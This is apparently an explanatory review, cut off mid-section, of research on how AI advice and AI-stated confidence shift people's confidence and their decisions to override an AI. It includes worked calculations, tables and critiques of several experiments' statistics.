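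The way an AI presents its answers can also affect people's confidence. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were more confident in their own answers when a language model listed its sources, though they opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. A similar effect predates chatbots. Colombatto and colleagues cite several studies in which looking things up on the internet inflated people's confidence in their own knowledge, even though search engines don't give a confidence level with their results.

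AI advice can raise experts' confidence too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first did this alone, then again two weeks later with an AI that showed its own estimate and marked the cells it had detected. Their average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale.

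Everyone did the AI round second and on the same images, so practice and familiarity could account for some of the increase in confidence. The experts also had reason to be more confident, because their average error fell from about 14 percentage points when they worked alone to about 12 with the AI. Since their accuracy rose along with their confidence, their calibration did not necessarily get worse.

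In the AI round, experts who were more confident in an estimate also tended to have moved further from their original figure toward the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence makes people rely more on the AI. But moving close to the AI's figure could equally make experts more confident, because they then have a second opinion that matches their own.

### Agreement raises confidence more than disagreement lowers it

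*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of agreement directly. The 81 participants read short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and answered again.

The researchers had written a recommendation for every possible diagnosis. For each participant, they randomly selected four of the eight cases in which the recommendation would match the person's own diagnosis, and in the other four it would differ. Agreement therefore didn't indicate that the person was right, although participants did not learn this until the end.

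| AI's recommendation | Answers | Confidence before | Confidence after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 324 | 4.46 | 5.42 | +0.96 |
| Disagreed | 324 | 4.42 | 4.34 | −0.09 |
| Disagreed, person kept their diagnosis | 176 | | | −0.36 |
| Disagreed, person switched | 148 | | | +0.24 |

When the AI agreed with people's diagnosis, their confidence rose by almost a full point. When it disagreed, average confidence stayed nearly unchanged because people who kept their diagnosis became less confident, while those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

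Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. They argue that someone equally sensitive to supporting and opposing evidence would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gain after agreement. But that isn't true when people are free to switch their answers.

Suppose someone gives their chosen diagnosis a 60% chance and the other two 20% each. They believe the AI is right 80% of the time and is equally likely to name either wrong diagnosis when it errs. If the AI agrees with them, their confidence should rise to 92%. If it disagrees, the AI's diagnosis becomes the most likely one, at 67%, so they should switch to it and end up more confident than they were at first. Good reasoning can therefore raise confidence in the final answer whether the AI agrees or disagrees.

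People who keep their answer provide a better test of bias. If the person in the example thinks the AI is right only half the time, agreement should raise their confidence to 75%, and disagreement should lower it to 50% without making them switch. The gain would then be one and a half times the loss. In the experiment, the gain after agreement was nearly three times the loss among people who kept their diagnosis. This suggests some real bias, but people who keep their answer may have been more confident to begin with or trusted the AI less, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

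For the question of convergence, it matters little whether the asymmetry is rational. An AI that agrees with people reasonably often will raise their average confidence in their final answers even if it never says how certain it is. If *q* is the share of questions on which it agrees, the results imply:

$$\text{average change} = 0.96\,q - 0.09\,(1-q)$$

Confidence rises by about 0.44 points when the AI agrees on half the questions, as in this experiment. It would rise at any agreement rate above about 9%.

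At the income experiment's agreement rate of roughly 69%, the formula gives a rise of 0.63 points, about a tenth of the 1-to-7 scale. Advised participants in that experiment shifted by five points between their first and final answers, which was also about a tenth of that experiment's scale. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but agreement alone seems enough to have produced a change of that size.

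Agreement would explain carry-over only if some of the extra confidence remained when people moved on to the next question. The data from the self-diagnosis experiment can test this, because participants rated their confidence in each new case before hearing the AI, and whether it had agreed with them on the previous case was random. If the extra confidence carries over, these first ratings should be higher after an agreement than after a disagreement. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues analyse only changes within a case, but they have made their data public.

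In an earlier experiment, Andreas Kappes and colleagues (2020) let people adjust a bet on their own judgement after seeing a human partner's. As Röthlingshöfer and colleagues summarise the results, agreement raised the bets more than disagreement lowered them, and people took account of how strongly the partner held an opinion only when the partner agreed. If people treat AIs in the same way, a very confident AI would add to their confidence when it agrees but reduce it only a little when it disagrees. On average, it would raise people's confidence, even among those who are already more confident than the AI, whereas convergence predicts that those people would become less confident.

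### The confidence people assume an AI has

People may assume an AI has a certain level of confidence even when it states none, which complicates comparisons between AIs that state their confidence and AIs that don't. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2023) found that observers attributed more confidence to AIs than to equally accurate people. Participants who see only an AI's answers might therefore find their own confidence drifting toward the high level they assume the AI has.

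Believing that they are working with a machine can in itself lower people's confidence. If it does, comparing people who work with an AI to people who work alone would mix this effect with any effect of the AI's stated confidence, and the two could partly cancel out. Experiments that give everyone an AI and vary only its stated confidence avoid this problem, because people in every group believe they are working with a machine.

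Listeners tend to use hesitations to judge how confident a speaker is, so an AI's manner of speaking might also suggest how sure it is. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues played half of the recommendations in a human-like voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat synthetic one. Agreement had almost the same effect in both voices, with a difference of 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.24). Participants rated the voices as equally competent but did not rate how confident they sounded, so it is unclear whether the voices differed in apparent certainty.

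### How the studies compare

| Study | What differed | When people rated their confidence | Direction of change | Does it test convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | The AI's certainty, which went with the claim | After the advice | Higher when the AI was more certain | No, the claims may have differed in difficulty |
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Type of uncertainty display, at random | After the advice | Lower with two of three displays | No, it did not compare levels of certainty |
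| Colombatto and colleagues, first study | Advice or none, by choice | Before and after each plan | Higher afterwards in people who declined advice | No, the AI stated no certainty |
| Colombatto and colleagues, second study | Advice or none, at random | Before and after each plan, including a later one made alone | No difference in average self-confidence | No, but it tests carry-over from advice in general |
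| Sabouri and colleagues | Style of advice | Before and after optional advice | Higher with all eight styles | No, it did not vary stated certainty |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Working alone, then with an AI | With each estimate, in rounds two weeks apart | Higher with the AI | No, the AI round always came second |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Agreement or disagreement, at random | Before and after the advice | Much higher after agreement, almost unchanged after disagreement | No, but it tests a rival explanation |

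## Do people feel more certain, or only say so?

The AI experiments described so far recorded how confident people said they were. To find out whether people also feel more certain, researchers have to compare those ratings with something else people do. They have mostly done this in experiments between people, where they also first noticed that confidence converges.

According to Blanchard and colleagues, an early study by Fusaroli and colleagues found that partners who made decisions together used increasingly similar language to express their confidence aloud. Pairs whose language converged more also gained more accuracy from working together.

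### Why matching a partner can help

In a 2017 experiment by Dan Bang and colleagues, partners answered separately and then saw each other's answer and confidence on a screen, without talking. The computer adopted the answer given with more confidence as their joint decision. The partners' average confidence levels were closer to each other than when they worked in isolation.

When a pair uses the answer of whichever partner states more confidence, the partners have a practical reason to match their confidence ratings. Suppose Ann and Ben each get a clear view of half the questions, independently of each other. Each is right 90% of the time with a clear view and 60% of the time without one. Ann rates her confidence at 95% with a clear view and 85% without one, while Ben rates his at 80% and 60%. The pair always uses Ann's answer, so it is right 75% of the time, the same as Ann alone. If they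 used the same two ratings, the pair would use the better-informed partner's answer whenever only one had a clear view, and it would be right 82.5% of the time.

Matching can hurt the pair's accuracy if Ben is less skilled than Ann. Suppose he is right 70% of the time with a clear view and only guesses without one. If he still gives the same ratings as Ann, his answers win too often, and the pair does slightly worse than Ann alone. The table assumes that the computer breaks ties at random.

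| How the partners rate their confidence | Pair's accuracy, equal skill | Pair's accuracy, Ben less skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Ann always higher | 75% | 75% |
| Same two ratings for both | 82.5% | 73.8% |
| True chance of being right | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Bang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their data and computer models. Matching works well for partners of similar ability and is reasonable when neither knows who is better, but it can mislead a pair about whose answer is more likely to be right. In the income experiment, the AI was more accurate than the participants, so matching its confidence resembles the case where Ben is less skilled.

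Pescetelli and Yeung removed the joint decision. In the middle phase of their experiment, each person saw their partner's first answer and confidence, watched the partner revise them in real time, and then gave a final answer. Although nobody needed a high confidence rating to win an argument, the partners' confidence converged almost immediately, and their accuracy improved slightly. Li and colleagues report that the influence on people's confidence persisted when they later answered questions alone.

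Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that matching reduces the effect of trait confidence, a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The remaining differences between partners' ratings then reflect how clearly each of them saw the question. That would make matching useful, but it doesn't explain how matching happens.

Confidence matching may also matter less when partners can talk. Blanchard and colleagues found that when pairs only exchanged ratings on a screen, those whose confidence converged more on a question gained more accuracy. Pairs who discussed their answers gained the most accuracy overall, but the degree of matching did not predict how much they gained.

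### Evidence, influence or imitation

A partner's confidence may be evidence of how hard a task is. If someone about as good at it as you is usually 90% sure, the task may be easier than you thought, so it is reasonable to feel more certain about your own answers. Friedemann and colleagues call this informational influence.

People may also adjust their ratings to keep their influence over a joint decision. A person who says 65% while their partner says 90% will rarely get their way, however good their answer is. Friedemann and colleagues call this normative influence, a term they also use for other social motives, such as wanting to share responsibility or not wanting to look incompetent.

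People may also imitate each other without meaning to, the way they pick up each other's words and gestures. Li and colleagues mention both unconscious imitation and deliberate attempts to adapt to a partner.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Ratings when alone again | Choices that depend on how sure people feel | When the partner is an AI |
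|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the task | Stay shifted until people learn how well they are doing | Change along with the ratings | Convergence if people think that tasks easy for the AI are easy for them |
| Keeping influence | Return to normal | Stay the same | Convergence only if the AI's confidence competes with theirs |
| Imitation | Stay shifted for a while, out of habit | Stay the same, at least at first | Convergence with any AI that shows ratings, unless people imitate machines less |

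A wish for influence doesn't easily explain a shift in stated confidence that lasts after the partner has gone, but evidence or imitation could. To tell these two apart, researchers need to measure choices that depend on how sure people feel.

### A choice that reveals private confidence

In a study by Friedemann and colleagues, participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.3 seconds, chose the box with more dots and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. On about a third of the questions, they could then look at an easier version before giving a final answer, and the only drawback was the extra time. A person who already feels sure has little reason to look again, so the researchers measured private confidence by whether participants declined the second look.

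On the other questions, participants saw a partner's answer and confidence after giving their own. The researchers told them that the partners were earlier participants who had done about as well as they had during practice, but a computer program generated both partners. One partner's confidence averaged about 67% and the other's about 92%, and both were right about 80% of the time. Each participant worked with both partners in random order, answering 125 questions with each.

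Participants rated their confidence before they saw the partner's answer to the same question, so any difference between the two partners' effects must have carried over from earlier questions. The design also addresses the main alternative explanations for the shift in the income experiment. The partners were equally accurate, so they should have agreed with participants about equally often. Familiarity and easy-looking questions should not have favoured either partner, because their order was random.

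Participants did two versions of the task on separate days. In one, they got no feedback. In the other, the computer chose the participant's or the partner's answer, whichever had the higher confidence, and everyone learned after each question whether the answers were right. The first experiment had 29 people and used the dots in both versions. The second had 59 and used the dots in one version and a colour task in the other.

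| Version | Experiment | Rise in reported confidence with the 92% partner (points) | Declined a second look more often with the 92% partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1 | 4.5 | Yes, but p = .09 |
| No feedback | 2 | 5.7 | Yes, but p = .10 |
| Joint decision with feedback | 1 | 7.4 | No, slightly less often (p = .25) |
| Joint decision with feedback | 2 | 7.5 | No, slightly less often (p = .41) |

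The changes in reported confidence are substantial and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001 for all four). Participants rated their confidence only about five points higher when they were right than when they were wrong, so changing partners affected their ratings about as much as being right did.

The two partners' average confidence differed by 25 points, so without feedback, people's confidence moved by 18% to 23% of that difference. This is an estimate of *k*, the strength of convergence. Participants in the income experiment may have moved a similar amount, a fifth of the way toward the AI's level, so convergence could account for that whole shift if people respond to an AI as they do to a human partner.

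Friedemann and colleagues did not include a period without a partner, so their results do not show how much the confident partner raised people's confidence and how much the unconfident one lowered it.

People's confidence ratings distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones equally well with both partners, which matters for deciding when to overrule someone. The area under the type 2 ROC curve, which measures this metacognitive sensitivity, was 0.66 with either partner in the first experiment and 0.67 with either in the second. People were therefore not simply repeating their partner's usual number.

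### How strong is the evidence from behaviour?

Friedemann and colleagues conclude that people felt more certain in the version without feedback, but changed only the confidence they reported in the joint decisions. The behavioural evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the evidence that reports changed.

Their main prediction was that the partner's confidence would affect second looks differently in the two versions. In the first experiment, the test of this prediction gave F(1, 28) = 4.8. The paper reports p < .01, but the correct value is about .04. The second experiment had twice as many people but gave a weaker result, F(1, 58) = 3.1, p = .08. In the version without feedback, the partner's confidence had no statistically significant effect on second looks in either experiment.

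The effect was in the same direction in both experiments. Combining their results for the version without feedback, using Stouffer's method (a standard one), gives a p-value of about .02. That is some evidence of a real change in private confidence, though Friedemann and colleagues altered the second experiment in response to the results of the first. If the true effect is about the size estimated from these data, an experiment would need roughly 125 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

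Declining a second look is also a rough measure of how sure someone feels. People asked for one on about 45% of the questions they had got wrong and 36% of those they had got right, so their choices reflected their confidence, but not very closely. Some participants looked again on 1% of questions and others on 99%. People at these extremes could have become more or less certain without changing how often they looked again.

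A question-by-question analysis supports the distinction between feeling more certain and only saying so. In the joint decisions, people who gave the same rating behaved differently depending on their partner. They declined the second look more often than their rating would suggest with the 67% partner, and less often with the 92% partner (p < .05 in the first experiment and p < .01 in the second). A person who said 75% seems to have felt surer with the unconfident partner than with the confident one, because the partner had changed people's reports more than their feelings.

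Without feedback, people behaved about the same at a given rating, whichever partner they had (p = .40 and .48), so ratings and feelings may have changed together. But the ratings had shifted less in this version, so a mismatch would have been harder to detect.

Payment gave people some reason to be honest in the version without feedback. They lost money according to the squared gap between their confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If someone believes their chance of being right is *p* but reports *c*, the expected penalty is:

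$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2 = p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

The penalty is lowest when *c* equals *p*, but a small exaggeration raises it very little. Someone with a 70% chance of being right can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.2125 if they say 75%, an increase of about 1%. The payments would hardly have discouraged someone from shifting their ratings by five points out of habit.

The effect of doing one version before the other also favours the idea that people converge because they use a partner's confidence as evidence, since simple imitation shouldn't depend on how well people know their own ability. In the first experiment, the predicted pattern was stronger among people who did the version without feedback first. Friedemann and colleagues think that those who began with feedback had already learned how good they were at judging dots, so they had less to learn from a partner's confidence.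 In the second experiment, which used a different task in each version, the order made no detectable difference (p = .67).

The two versions differed in feedback, payment and how the final decision was made, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference in behaviour.

### Faster answers, smaller pupils and larger wagers

Other researchers have looked for private confidence in the brain and body. In *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, Friedemann and colleagues had 28 people judge which way a field of dots was moving. Only then did participants learn which of four simulated partners they had for that question, so the partner could not have affected their judgement. They then rated their confidence, and the more confident answer became the group's decision. The researchers report that private confidence and its translation into a public rating involved partly different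 areas of the frontal cortex. People can apparently keep their private confidence separate from the confidence they report when they have a reason to.

Esmaily and colleagues found signs that people's feelings of certainty change as well. In *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, their two small groups also judged moving dots with simulated partners they believed were human. People gave higher confidence ratings and answered faster with a confident partner, but their accuracy did not detectably change. Their pupils were larger between questions when they had an unconfident partner. Pupils tend to widen when people are uncertain, so this suggests that people did more than copy their partner's ratings. But pupils also respond to effort, surprise and arousal, as the researchers acknowledge.

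This result is in some tension with Friedemann and colleagues' finding. Esmaily and colleagues used joint decisions and feedback, and under those conditions Friedemann and colleagues found that people's second looks did not follow their partner's confidence. Pupils may be a more sensitive measure of private confidence, or a confident partner may affect arousal without affecting how sure people feel about their answers. The study had too few participants for the pupil data to show which explanation is right.

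Esmaily and colleagues also built a model of how a partner's confidence could alter a decision. In the model, evidence for "left" and "right" builds up in two competing counters, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer. The model's confidence is the average gap between the counters while the dots are on the screen. A partner's confidence adds the same extra input to both counters, so they rise faster and the gap between them widens. The model then answers sooner and with more confidence, but it is right no more often, because the extra input favors neither direction.

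When the researchers linked two copies of the model, so that each received input in proportion to the other's last confidence, the copies' confidence converged. People's confidence could therefore converge while they are making a decision, before they choose a rating. Recordings of electrical brain activity fit this account, since a signal that reflects the build-up of evidence also varied with the partner's confidence.

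In *Confidence over competence*, pairs used joysticks to track the direction of a moving cloud of dots while each person watched the other's responses. Tilting the joystick further was a wager that made the target harder to hit but increased the reward for hitting it. Partners earned their own rewards and made no joint decisions, so a larger wager did not give anyone more influence.

In 38 of 50 pairs, partners were closer in confidence when they played together than when they played alone. Overall, people wagered more with a partner, but their accuracy did not improve. The least confident people gained a lot of confidence, and the most confident lost very little. Blanchard and colleagues cite another experiment in which the less confident partner's confidence also changed more. If people respond to AIs in the same way, a confident AI would raise an unsure person's confidence more than an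 unsure AI would lower a confident person's.

A wager is better evidence of private confidence than a rating, because exaggerating costs money. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that people might simply be tilting the joystick further when the dots moved more coherently. The researchers replied that people also tilted further when coherence stayed the same, and that changes in tilt followed changes in accuracy by about a third of a second. But most people also earned more when they played with a partner, so they may have learned from watching their partner that larger wagers pay.

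That can't explain the results with a computer-controlled partner, which was very accurate but always wagered moderately. Participants thought they were playing with an experimenter. About two-thirds of them were more accurate than with a human partner, yet about two-thirds wagered less, even though more accurate players could have earned more by wagering more. They seem to have followed the partner's confidence at some cost to themselves.

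### After the partner has gone

Among experiments that varied the partner's confidence, those by Einar Andreassen and two colleagues are the closest to the income experiment. Participants judged moving dots alone, then with a partner, then alone again. Birkbeck's *Confidence is contagious, scientists find* reports that the experiments involved more than 200 people and that a program played the partner, with either consistently high or consistently low confidence. Participants' confidence ratings moved toward the partner's, and those who had worked with the confident partner stayed more confident once they were alone.

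The two groups differed in their partner's confidence, so comparing them gives better evidence of lasting convergence than a change from one stage to the next. The comparison also shows that the effect goes in both directions, since people with the unconfident partner remained less confident. BBC Science Focus's *A seriously weird study just proved confidence is contagious* notes that the experiments used a single visual task and did not measure the effect in the longer term.

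Andreassen, Frith and Yon conclude that changing how confident we sound to others can change how confident we feel. If so, even a confidence rating given for show could affect how confident a person feels later. Their computer modelling suggests that people learn how confident to be from their own performance and the confidence others express.

However, a confidence rating that someone gives alone is still a report of how certain they feel. Since the higher ratings persist when people work alone, people were probably not only trying to impress or outvote their partner, but they could still have formed a habit of using higher numbers.

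Such habits are a realistic concern. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making* (2025) found that factors that influence which answer people tend to choose also affect their confidence ratings. This happened even when people earned more for one answer than for the other, which is no evidence about which answer is right. Friedemann and colleagues cite earlier work in which the confidence people expressed in one task influenced their ratings in another. The best test of whether people feel more certain would be to offer them a second look, or a wager, after the partner has gone.

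### When people know the partner is an AI

Computer programs played the partners in most of these experiments, so software can produce convergence. But the participants thought their partners were people, whereas participants in the income experiment knew they were working with an AI.

If people use a partner's confidence as evidence, its effect should depend on who they think the partner is. Friedemann and colleagues told participants that their partners were about as good at the task as they were, so a partner's confidence was informative about how well the participant was doing. An AI's confidence is less informative about this. For example, a calculator can do long multiplication reliably, but that doesn't make it any easier for a person, and someone who understands this has no reason to become more confident in their own answer.

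People may not make this distinction, though. Friedemann and colleagues describe an experiment by Wittmann and colleagues in which people overestimated their own ability after cooperating with a better partner, and underestimated it after competing with one. An AI adviser is usually presented as something to cooperate with, and it may well be more able than the person it advises.

The wish to keep one's influence seems less likely to explain why people's confidence ratings converge on an AI's. In the income experiment, convergence was not detectably stronger in the peer role, where a high rating could make a person's answer win. But those participants may have cared little about winning, because even the AI was not accurate enough to earn the bonus. Friedemann and colleagues based rewards on the accuracy of the joint decisions, so their participants had more reason to care whose answer won.

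People also do not imitate everyone equally. *The social transmission of overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and Tenney, 2021) tested in six studies whether people adjust their view of themselves to the confidence around them. In one study, The Psychologist reports, students were influenced by partners from their own university but not by partners they associated with a rival. If people see an AI as an outsider, its confidence might not affect theirs. These studies were about people's tendency to rate themselves too highly compared with others, so the result may not apply to confidence in individual answers.

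*Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Rémi Sanchez and colleagues in which 14 people worked with two partners that performed identically. When participants thought their partner was a machine, they were less confident in their first answers, although they were right just as often, and they changed their answers to match the partner's more often. Sanchez suggests that they assumed the machine was better, even though the researchers had told them it wasn't. The experiment did not test whether a confident machine would have affected them differently from an unsure one.

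An AI might change how certain people feel, or only how certain they say they are. If it changes only what they say, they will probably act on their own judgement much as before, but anyone who relies on their ratings could be misled. For example, a doctor who has worked with a confident AI might write "90% certain" in a patient's notes but privately feel less sure and order another test. A colleague who reads the notes might see no need for one.

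If the AI changes how certain people feel, and not only what they say, they may become worse at judging it. Pescetelli (2017), in *On the Use of Metacognitive Signals to Navigate the Social World*, found that people who get no feedback use their own confidence to work out how reliable an adviser is. When they feel sure, they rate an adviser as more reliable for agreeing with them and less reliable for disagreeing. Someone who feels more confident because of the AI would then give it more credit each time they agree, even when both are wrong.

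## When does borrowed confidence spoil the decision to override?

Borrowed confidence causes most of its harm when a person and an AI disagree, because the person then has to choose between two answers. A simple rule for choosing well helps identify which kinds of convergence lead to worse choices.

### The rule for a disagreement

Take a question with two possible answers that seemed equally likely beforehand. The person has confidence *h* in one answer, and the AI has confidence *a* in the other. Assume that both are well calibrated at every level of confidence and that they make their mistakes independently. Exactly one of them is right, so the person's chance of being right is:

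$$P(\text{person right}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a)+a(1-h)}$$

This is above one half whenever *h* is greater than *a*, so the person should override the AI if they are more confident than it is, and otherwise take its answer. If the person is 90% confident and the AI is 80% confident, the person is right in about 69% of such disagreements.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive a similar rule for questions with any number of options. The person compares their own confidence with the AI's actual accuracy at the confidence level it states. If an AI is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, a person who is 75% confident should override it.

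Someone who follows the rule and takes the more confident answer is right as often as that answer is, counting both agreements and disagreements. If the person is 85% confident and the AI is 68% confident, they keep their own answer and are right 85% of the time. This makes it easy to work out how much a change in confidence would reduce accuracy.

### How convergence can lead to the wrong choice

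The cases in this part are invented illustrations, not experimental results.

Suppose a person is 90% confident in their answer and the AI is 80% confident in the other one. If the person moves their confidence halfway toward the AI's, it drops to 85%. That is still higher than the AI's, so an exact comparison would lead to the same decision, but people don't compare confidence exactly. If the gap they perceive varies around the true gap with a standard deviation of 5 points, they make the better choice, keeping their own answer, 98% of the time when the gap is 10 points and 84% of the time when it is 5. Their own answer is right only 69% of the time in these disagreements, so the accuracy of their final decisions falls from about 68% to 63%.

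When a person's confidence moves toward the AI's *average* confidence, as in carry-over, their decision can change even if they compare their own confidence with the AI's without error. Imagine someone who is 60% confident in one answer while the AI, which usually states 80%, is 65% confident in the other. They should take the AI's answer. If their confidence has moved halfway toward 80%, they rate themselves at 70% and override the AI. They are then right in 45% of such disagreements, instead of the 55% they would get by taking the AI's answer.

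This kind of reversal happens only when the person's confidence and the AI's are on the same side of the AI's usual level, here 80%. If both are below 80%, the pull toward 80% can raise the person's confidence above that of a slightly more confident AI, so they override too often. If both are above 80%, the pull can lower the person's confidence below that of a slightly less confident AI, so they defer too often. For example, a person at 95% who moves halfway to 80% falls to 87.5% and would wrongly defer to an AI at 90%.

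If every rating rises by the same amount, the person's decisions suffer only if they keep the same threshold for overriding. Someone who knows they rate themselves 10 points too high can require a 10-point lead before overriding, and will then make the same choices as before the shift. But without feedback, they are unlikely to find out that their ratings have risen.

The table compares these changes for a person who is 60% confident on half of the questions and 85% on the other half. The AI is 68% confident on half of the questions and 92% on the other half, and all four combinations are equally common. Before any shift, both are perfectly calibrated, so the person alone would be right 72.5% of the time and the AI alone 80%.

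| Change in the person's ratings | New ratings | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% and 85% | 84.3% |
| A fifth of the way to 80% | 64% and 84% | 84.3% |
| Halfway to 80% | 70% and 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Always 80% | 80% and 80% | 82.3% |
| Plus 10 points, same threshold | 70% and 95% | 80.5% |
| Plus 10 points, threshold also raised by 10 | 70% and 95% | 84.3% |

Moving a fifth of the way, roughly the shift estimated for the income experiment, does no harm here because neither of the person's ratings crosses one of the AI's. With other numbers it would sometimes lead to the wrong choice, but only when the person and the AI started out almost equally confident, and then the wrong choice does little harm. The uniform rise does more damage because it also affects the questions on which the person was already fairly sure.

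Borrowed confidence can mislead people even when they agree with the AI. If a person is 70% confident and an AI independently reaches the same answer with 80% confidence, multiplying the odds gives about 90%. But if the person's rating already includes half of the AI's confidence, measured in log-odds, it would be 82% instead of 70%. Combining that with the AI's 80% would give 95%, because part of the AI's confidence is counted twice. A person who thinks the risk of error is 5% when it is really 10% may skip a worthwhile check.

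The same inflated rating can also lead to a bad decision when the person and the AI disagree. With their own confidence at 82%, the person would override an AI that states 80% confidence, although their true chance of being right is only 37%.

### When the person and the AI share evidence

People can count evidence twice even when their confidence hasn't moved toward the AI's. If a person and an AI read the same profile, their judgements rest on the same evidence, so multiplying their odds overstates how much their agreement proves. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, they use a mathematical model to work out when it makes AI advice harmful.

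Whether borrowed confidence spoils the decision to override depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, advice helps even people who ignore the overlap. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, while a sufficiently capable one improves them. If the overlap is large, either the person or the AI should decide alone, the person while the AI is weak and the AI once it is strong.

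Shared evidence also changes the override rule. Suppose a doctor and an AI both see a test result that favours diagnosis A by 4 to 1, and the AI bases its 80% confidence in A only on that result. The doctor has also examined the patient and, taking everything into account, is 70% confident in diagnosis B. If that 70% is well calibrated, the doctor should override the AI, even though the AI's confidence is higher, because the doctor's figure already takes the test into account. This reasoning would not justify an override if the doctor's 70% came partly from the AI's usual confidence.

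Shared mistakes limit how much even the best combination of two judgements can achieve. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, modelled how people and image classifiers labelled distorted photographs. They estimated that the underlying scores two judges gave each label had a correlation of about 0.4 when the judges were a person and a machine, and about 0.7 when both were people.

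Their formula can show how much such correlations reduce accuracy. If two judges are each right on 70% of two-option questions and their scores are uncorrelated, the best combination is right about 77% of the time. This falls to 73% at a correlation of 0.4 and 72% at 0.7. A person who blends their confidence with the AI's on each question makes the two more alike, and so probably loses some of the benefit of a second judge.

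However, a higher correlation can help when the judges differ greatly in ability. Steyvers and colleagues show that raising the correlation lowers joint accuracy only while the correlation is smaller than the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger's. They measure ability by how strongly a judge's scores favour the right label.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions for when a person and an AI together outperform either alone. Across several forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet these conditions by default, and prompting them to make different mistakes from people helped little.

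### Whose calibration got worse?

In the income experiment, Li and colleagues grouped participants by how their self-confidence compared with their own accuracy and with the AI's average of 80.4%. These two comparisons determined whether convergence improved a person's calibration.

| Participants in stage 2 | Number | Effect of moving toward 80.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, but less confident than the AI | 201 | Worse calibration |
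| Overconfident and more confident than the AI | 25 | Better calibration |
| Underconfident and less confident than the AI | 44 | Better until confidence reaches accuracy, then worse |
| Underconfident, but more confident than the AI | 0 | Worse calibration |

About three-quarters of participants were therefore in the group that convergence makes more overconfident. The sorting uses stage 2 ratings, so this group would also include anyone who had been underconfident before the AI raised their ratings.

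Seeing the AI probably added little to participants' overconfidence. In stage 2, their self-confidence averaged roughly 73% and their accuracy was about 64%, a gap of nine points. The distance between their self-confidence and the AI's average confidence had shrunk by only about two points, so most of the overconfidence was there before anyone saw the AI.

Li and colleagues support their account with correlations between expected calibration error (ECE) and the distance between a person's confidence and the AI's average, controlling for accuracy. In stage 2, the correlation was .985 among the 25 overconfident people above the AI's average and −.797 among the 201 below it. These correlations follow largely from how the two measures are calculated, so they aren't strong evidence that convergence changed calibration.

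If two people are both right 64% of the time, but one is 84% confident on average and the other 90%, their overconfidence is 20 and 26 points, and their distance from the AI's 80.4% is 3.6 and 9.6 points. Both measures differ by six points because each is average confidence minus a fixed number. When a person is overconfident in every bin, their ECE equals their overconfidence, so the correlation between ECE and distance has to be close to 1 for people more confident than the AI. For overconfident people less confident than the AI, distance falls as confidence rises, so the correlation has to be negative.

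Among the 44 underconfident people, it was positive but only .313, probably because their confidence was close to their accuracy and chance variation within the bins made up much of their ECE. The same pattern should appear in stage 1, before anyone had seen the AI. Measuring the effect of convergence would require comparing each person's ECE across stages.

It seems more worrying that participants' confidence became less related to their accuracy after stage 1. In that stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (r = .172, p = .005). The correlation fell to .058 in stage 2 and .025 in stage 3, neither distinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of poorer calibration overall.

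The fall in the correlation between accuracy and confidence could be due to chance. A simple test that treats the correlations as independent gives p ≈ .18 for the change from stage 1 to stage 2 and p ≈ .09 from stage 1 to stage 3. The correlation was weak from the start, when differences in accuracy accounted for only 3% of the variation in confidence.

These correlations show whether better participants were more confident than worse ones. They also don't measure metacognitive sensitivity, which is how much more confident a person is when right than when wrong. Someone deciding whether to override needs that sensitivity to judge which of their own answers are more likely to be right. Every participant could have the same average accuracy and confidence, say 75%, and still be much surer when right than when wrong.

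In Friedemann and colleagues' experiments with simulated human partners, this sensitivity was the same whether the partner was confident or unconfident. This does not rule out harm, because moving every rating halfway toward 80% leaves the area under the type 2 ROC curve unchanged, yet some ratings may cross the AI's. A better measure here would be how well the difference between the person's confidence and the AI's predicts who is right when they disagree.

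### Did poorly calibrated people override too often?

Among people who had the AI as an adviser, those with a higher ECE rejected correct advice more often (under-reliance, r = .335) and followed wrong advice less often (over-reliance, r = −.234). Their final accuracy was also lower (r = −.215). Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since people who are surer of themselves are less willing to take advice, right or wrong.

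This explanation is plausible, but differences in accuracy could produce the same three correlations. Li and colleagues measure both kinds of error as a percentage of all questions, and they do not report controlling for accuracy here. Someone who makes more mistakes has more opportunities to reject correct advice and fewer right answers to give up. They are also more overconfident than a more accurate person with the same level of confidence.

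The table shows two hypothetical people who are equally willing to take advice. In this example, the AI is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of theirs.

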